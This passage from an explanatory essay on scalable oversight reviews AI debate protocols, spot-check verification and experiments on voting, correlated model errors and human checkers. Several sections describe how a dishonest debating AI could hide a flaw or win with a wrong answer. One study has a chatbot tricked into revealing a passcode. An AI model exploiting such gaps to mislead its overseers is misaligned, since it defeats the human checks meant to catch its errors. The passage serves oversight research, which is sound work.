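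For the second objection, Dai replaced the human with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one particular program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overwrite them all and leave Alice with nothing to support her argument. Irving's reply didn't address this example.

The same thing could happen in a debate about a transit plan. If fewer than one in a million ordinary questions concern a particular city's trams, an ε of one in a million lets Bob overwrite all the answers about them. The rule could instead limit Bob to a fraction of the questions within each debate. But then the human would have to be reliable on every topic separately, and misconceptions tend to cluster in particular topics.

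### Asking for estimates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments by giving Bob an easier job. Alice still splits a claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gets a small reward at the start that is larger on average when Bob thinks Alice's answer is more likely to be right. After that, Alice gains only by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

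Suppose Alice makes an argument with b subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/b chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/b. If Alice does this again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1/b². Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flawed argument when she can't find the flaw either.

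This protection works whether or not the argument is stable, but stability matters when Alice is honest. Suppose Alice presents a valid proof with 50 steps, and Bob insists that exactly one step is wrong without saying which. Bob gives each step a 98% chance of being valid and the conclusion no chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can only point to steps where his estimate is off by two percentage points. In a stable (low-sensitivity) argument, Bob can't be so wrong about the conclusion without being noticeably wrong about some subclaim.

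In a debate with d levels, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but about one in six million if ρ is 50, which leaves very little signal to train on. The number of subclaims, b, also has to stay small, because the theorem's bound on the size of the program Bob needs includes the factor 2^(3b). This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The theorem guarantees correct answers only on average, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to some questions.

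### The price of a sensitive argument

The protocol of Li and colleagues gives a guarantee for each individual question. Alice splits the claim and states an answer to every subclaim. If the answers don't add up to the claim, or if their sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to the weights that define ρ. They repeat this until they reach a leaf, and the human judges whether Alice's answer there is right.

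Bob can pick subclaims at random, without knowing which are false. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but most of them don't, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least about a quarter of the time. In general, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each step and reaches a false leaf after d steps with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so it takes on the order of ρ^d debates to expose a false answer.

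| Sensitivity limit ρ | ρ^d for two levels | ρ^d for three levels | ρ^d for five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 312,500,000 |

With a limit of 4 and three levels, running about 290 debates gives a 99% chance of catching a false answer. If each step has 99 subclaims, the full tree has 970,299 leaves.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if it treats the human as a black box, asking questions without examining how the human arrives at the answers. Suppose that a tree has d levels, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every leaf asks a different question. However a checker distributes its questions, some set of leaves receives at most 1/ρ^d of them on average, and wrong answers at those leaves would reverse the conclusion. To be right 95% of the time whether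 the claim is true or false, the checker has to ask at least 0.9ρ^d questions. For a tree with a sensitivity of 50 and three levels, that is 112,500 questions.

The guarantee assumes that the human judges the leaves correctly. Random mistakes could hide the evidence of a lie. With a limit of 4 and five levels, a dishonest Alice might lose only one debate in 1,024. If the human misjudges 1% of leaves, an honest Alice loses about one debate in 100, roughly ten times as often. Using a majority vote among several people to reduce these mistakes takes little extra work, because each debate reaches only one leaf.

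### Spot checks without an opponent

Debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of which must be honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single system can prove its answer to a checker that does not trust it if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers it uses never changes the result.

In the fastest version of the method for robust computations, the AI system records every question in the computation and the answer it expects a human to give. It then sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so it can't alter the record later, and proves that the record leads to the claimed result. The checker picks some entries at random and asks the human those questions.

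Suppose the result can't change unless more than 1% of the answers do. A record that leads to a false result must then contain more than 1% wrong answers, and about 460 random checks will find one 99% of the time. The number of checks is the same for ten thousand answers as for ten billion. This version is secure only against systems with limited computing power, an assumption that another version avoids by using more checks.

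Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no such method works for every computation. If one wrong answer could change the result, the checker has to verify every answer. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because human judgment is prone to error and a result that changes when a few human answers change doesn't mean much.

Checking all the leaves of a tree with equal probability is less efficient than following the weights. The three-level tree of two-thirds majorities tolerates errors at only about 0.5% of its leaves, so uniform checking takes about 910 checks, while following the weights takes about 290 debates. Chen and colleagues' method also requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas the subclaims in Li and colleagues' protocol can emerge along the way, as they can in a deliberation tree.

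### Arguments that these rules exclude

A mathematical proof with 100 steps has a sensitivity of 100, because every step has to be valid. A limit of 4 would exclude it, and so would a rule that lets the critic overwrite even one step. Developers can give formal proofs to a proof checker instead, but many legal, financial and engineering arguments also need every step to hold and have no such checker.

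Claims that nothing is wrong have the same form. If a transit plan is safe only if none of 99 possible hazards is present, one overlooked hazard reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 99. The opposite claim can be much easier to defend. To show that the plan is unsafe, Alice only has to establish one hazard, such as a gas main in the path of the tunnel, and if it is the only one, ρ is 1. Bob then knows which subclaim to examine. But this argument fails under Irving's proposed rule if Bob can overwrite the answer about the gas main. It also isn't robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, because changing one answer changes the result. The rules therefore disagree about arguments that depend on one fact.

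An honest Alice also loses close calls. With a sensitivity limit of 4, she needs at least 66 of the 99 papers to support the claim. If only 55 do, she loses by arguing for the claim, but she would have to lie to deny that most papers support it. Her defeat therefore doesn't show that the opposite answer is right, and a user who needs a decision has to get it some other way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a way to make some of these arguments acceptable. Alice offers several independent pieces of evidence for each fact and takes the majority, instead of relying on one judgment. For example, a programmer who can't prove that every line of code is right could provide many tests. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people.

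Here too, the pieces of evidence need to be independent. The debate itself can't check whether they are, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a human judge could do so in general. If ten forecasts of tram ridership all use the same faulty passenger survey, for example, the stable version of the argument may reach a different conclusion from the original.

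## Do experiments show errors being corrected or compounded?

Voting has kept a language model free of errors for more than a million consecutive steps, on a task unusually well suited to voting. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin reported the experiment in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025.

The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more. A model that made an error on one move in 1,000 would complete the 20-disk puzzle about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ attempts.

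### One move per call

The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call included the rules, the current positions of the disks, the previous move and a method for finding the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The model replied with a move and the resulting positions, and a program passed these to the next call. No call included the reasoning behind earlier moves.

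For each move, the program collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a call is right with probability p, that calls err independently, and that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The chance that the whole task succeeds is the chance that a single step succeeds, raised to the power of the number of steps. The researchers used a lead of three votes, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake if one call in 1,000 is wrong.

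The table uses the same formula to show the lead needed for at least a 95% chance of success.

| Steps in the task | Calls wrong 0.1% of the time | Calls wrong 1% of the time | Calls wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 2 votes | 3 votes | 5 votes |
| About 1 million | 3 votes | 4 votes | 8 votes |
| About 1 billion | 4 votes | 6 votes | 11 votes |

The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so n steps take on the order of n log n computation, as they did for a tree with voting at every node. This holds only if the steps stay small, because answers must match completely to count as the same vote, and long sequences of moves rarely match. If calls err on 1% of moves, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the computation needed for the million-step task by more than 10,000.

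The program also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would be only one or two such moves in the whole puzzle, but without the discards there were many more.

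The system made every move correctly. One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes, far more than any other. In some calls, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 instead of disk 2. These calls also gave different destinations for disk 13, which split the wrong votes. The right answer eventually took the lead, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. If the model had usually misread the list in the same way, more votes would have made the mistake more certain, and one such move would have ruined the run.

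### How close the puzzle is to a circuit

The puzzle meets almost every condition of a threshold theorem. Each move has exactly one right answer, and a program can tell whether two answers match and count the votes without error. The researchers supplied the method, so no model had to decide how to split the problem. The task is also a chain rather than a tree, so no overseer had to weigh several conclusions against each other. An assessment of a transit plan has none of these features.

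A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a deliberation tree. GPT-4.1 mini had to multiply large numbers by splitting each problem into two simpler ones, splitting those again, and combining the results, with up to five levels of splitting. Several calls proposed ways to split a problem, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system chose answers the same way. As the number of votes rose, accuracy rose to 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers. Voting helped even though the voters were fallible and the system chose its own subquestions. But a multiplication problem has a single right answer and well-known ways to split it.

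### Checkers that can reject an answer

Most questions have many good answers, so a program can't just count matching ones. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) tested a method in which one model call writes an answer and several others vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the system discards the answer and generates a new one.

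They tried this on two tasks where models often failed. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 62% of the time. Adding six copies of the same model as checkers reduced the failure rate to 15.6%. In the other task, a customer service chatbot had to keep a passcode secret from a user who tried to trick it. It revealed the passcode 22% of the time without checkers and 3.2% of the time with six. The paper says that four of the six checkers had to approve, but its formula matches the reported results only if three were enough.

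On the maths problem, the checkers approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. As with the repeated checks that Aksu analysed, a modest difference was enough to filter out most of the failures. But the system had to generate 2,405 answers to get 1,000 that passed, and each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

Watts and Sokol project that more checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion, at about 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer on the maths problem and 160 times on the passcode task. If all wrong answers were equally easy to catch, the figures would be 50 and 41 times. The extra cost comes from unusually convincing wrong answers, which make up a growing share of those that get through.

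These projections come from samples of no more than 100 answers per task. They hold only if some right answer wins approval more often than every wrong one. Samples this small can't show that, because a very convincing wrong answer might turn up only once in 1,000 attempts. If one exists, adding checkers and demanding more approvals would eventually favour it over the right answers.

### When copies share the same wrong belief

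The Hanoi votes worked because the model nearly always chose the right move. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested what happens when models can't answer reliably, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 models for rough estimates of 529 quantities, collected about 2.5 million answers, and averaged the estimates of up to 30 copies of the same model. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of one.

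For the typical model, a team of 30 copies had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. If the copies had been as likely to guess too high as too low on each question, averaging would have cut the error by 74% to 79%.

The copies didn't influence each other. On any given question, one copy's deviation from the model's average answer was unrelated to another's. But the average answer was wrong by different amounts on different questions. These differences accounted for about 91% of the variation in error and made 30 copies equivalent to only about 1.1 independent estimates. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern for workers who never communicate but find the same questions hard.

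Discussion didn't fix the shared error either. After two rounds in which the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own, their estimates were 93% less spread out, but their average error on each question had hardly changed. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models make this problem worse. It reports that larger models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent.

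The estimation study used fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Stronger models would know more of the answers, but they may also give the same answer more consistently when asked again. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on people's behalf, five times for each person. Anthropic's Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs were no better than one for the group of voters whom the models represented worst.

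*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to make the copies think differently on competition mathematics by giving each its own strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the goal. This didn't improve the vote, but using a better model did.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, but they still share many. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%.

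Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they have a larger share of them in common. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing similarly leaves programs with fewer faults but a larger share in common.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged short texts, for example deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each of three datasets, Kohli compared the majority's accuracy with a simulation in which the models had the same individual weaknesses but erred independently.

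| Dataset | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent | Worth how many independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | About 94% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | About 92% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | About 96% | 2.5 |

The last column comes from a standard formula. If the errors of k voters have an average correlation of r, the voters are worth

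k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. On MNLI, r was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, where independence predicts fewer than one. Giving more weight to the more accurate models recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. If nine models all read a sentence in an unpopular but defensible way, that would count as nine failures. Kohli's estimates for human annotators were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but people have an advantage when a majority of people defines the right answer.

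The results on questions of law are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote missed some of these answers because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

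A mixed panel still does better than copies of an average member. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams of copies of those models. But no mixture they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A designer who knows which model is best would therefore do about as well by using copies of it, although the best model may be unknown in a tree of hard questions.

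The designer can also require more than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In this model, correlated errors leave some risk of a wrong decision however large the committee is. But if wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, the designer can use the model to choose how many votes to require for acceptance. This changes which mistakes the committee makes, which may matter more to an overseer than a small gain in accuracy.

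### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The errors discussed so far had a shared cause in the question. In a long conversation, the model's own record of earlier turns can also be a shared cause. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a list of common words, each paired with a number. Each turn gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

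The models' error rate rose as the conversation went on, though a constant rate can also produce a decline like that. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count again.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversations so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models were nearly perfect on turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

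The threshold theorems allow a gate's errors to depend on what happens elsewhere only if its error rate stays below a fixed limit. A model whose error rate rises with its past errors may start below that limit and end above it. Voting then helps little, and in these experiments it only slightly increased the length of task that models could complete.

Two other changes worked better. Qwen3 models that reason before answering weren't affected by earlier mistakes, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Removing the history also helped models that answer directly. The Hanoi system left out the history from the start, so each call received only the current positions and the last move. A deliberation tree does something similar by giving each overseer a question and a few subanswers. This works as long as a short message can hold everything the next overseer needs, which is easy for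 the positions of 20 disks and much harder for a planner's reasons for buying land by the river.

### Teams that share a budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and crafting objects in Minecraft. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less.

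| Arrangement | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% |
| Agents work separately, and their outputs are joined together | 37.0% |
| A lead agent assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% |
| Agents debate as equals | 47.7% |
| A lead agent plus some direct discussion | 45.2% |

The paper is best known for the claim that separate agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while a lead agent limits this to 4.4-fold. Those figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of the extra work caused by coordination problems, not of how often teams fail. Separate agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate of 53%.

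Even that isn't evidence against redundancy, because nobody compared the separate agents' outputs or took a vote. The setup was closer to a tree with no error correction. Where agents did check each other's work, there were 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. The overall success rate barely changed, which suggests that coordination overhead cancelled out much of the benefit. Christiano expected a similar loss when people have to spend part of their time arguing.

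Success depended far more on how well a task could be split than on how the team was organised. In financial analysis, a lead agent raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. In Minecraft crafting, a lead agent lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Crafting is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last, and the teams invented subtasks such as checking an inventory that everyone could already see.

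### People who check an AI's answers

Human overseers would often have to judge answers that an AI has already given them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first rated how likely each answer was to be right, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right, but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

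Participants were right 74% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. The half who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer were right 73% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. On questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI. Some treated this as confirmation, but in a hard subject, a non-expert may fail to find a contradiction because they don't know where to look.

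This makes a person a poor independent check on an answer they have already seen. If three people review the same wrong subanswer, they start with the same reason to believe it, and a vote among them may just repeat it. The designer of a tree could make their errors more independent by asking them to answer before seeing anyone else's reply, but on questions like these they would then lose a source that was right three times out of four.

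Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who talked to an AI model beat both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. That is a sensible way to score well on a test, but it doesn't protect people from the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves.

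An error rate of 26% to 27% is far above the limits for a tree with five subquestions per node, which were 1.67% with three subtrees per subquestion and 8.4% with seven. If people erred independently at this rate, a machine-counted vote among 39 of them at each node would still reduce the error to about 0.1%. But GPT-4 was wrong on 25% of the questions, so people who simply trusted it would err almost as often as these participants did, and voting wouldn't help because they would all err on the same questions. The 26% isn't an estimate of ε, because ε counts only the errors overseers make when the answers they receive are right, and a quarter of the answers here were wrong. The participants were also non-experts working on deliberately difficult questions, and a tree should give people much easier ones. The research organisation Ought came closer to those conditions in trials where each person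 worked on only a small part of a question. Even in such a trial, a wrong final answer can come from a poor choice of subquestions or from someone's mistake, and a single error rate doesn't separate the two.
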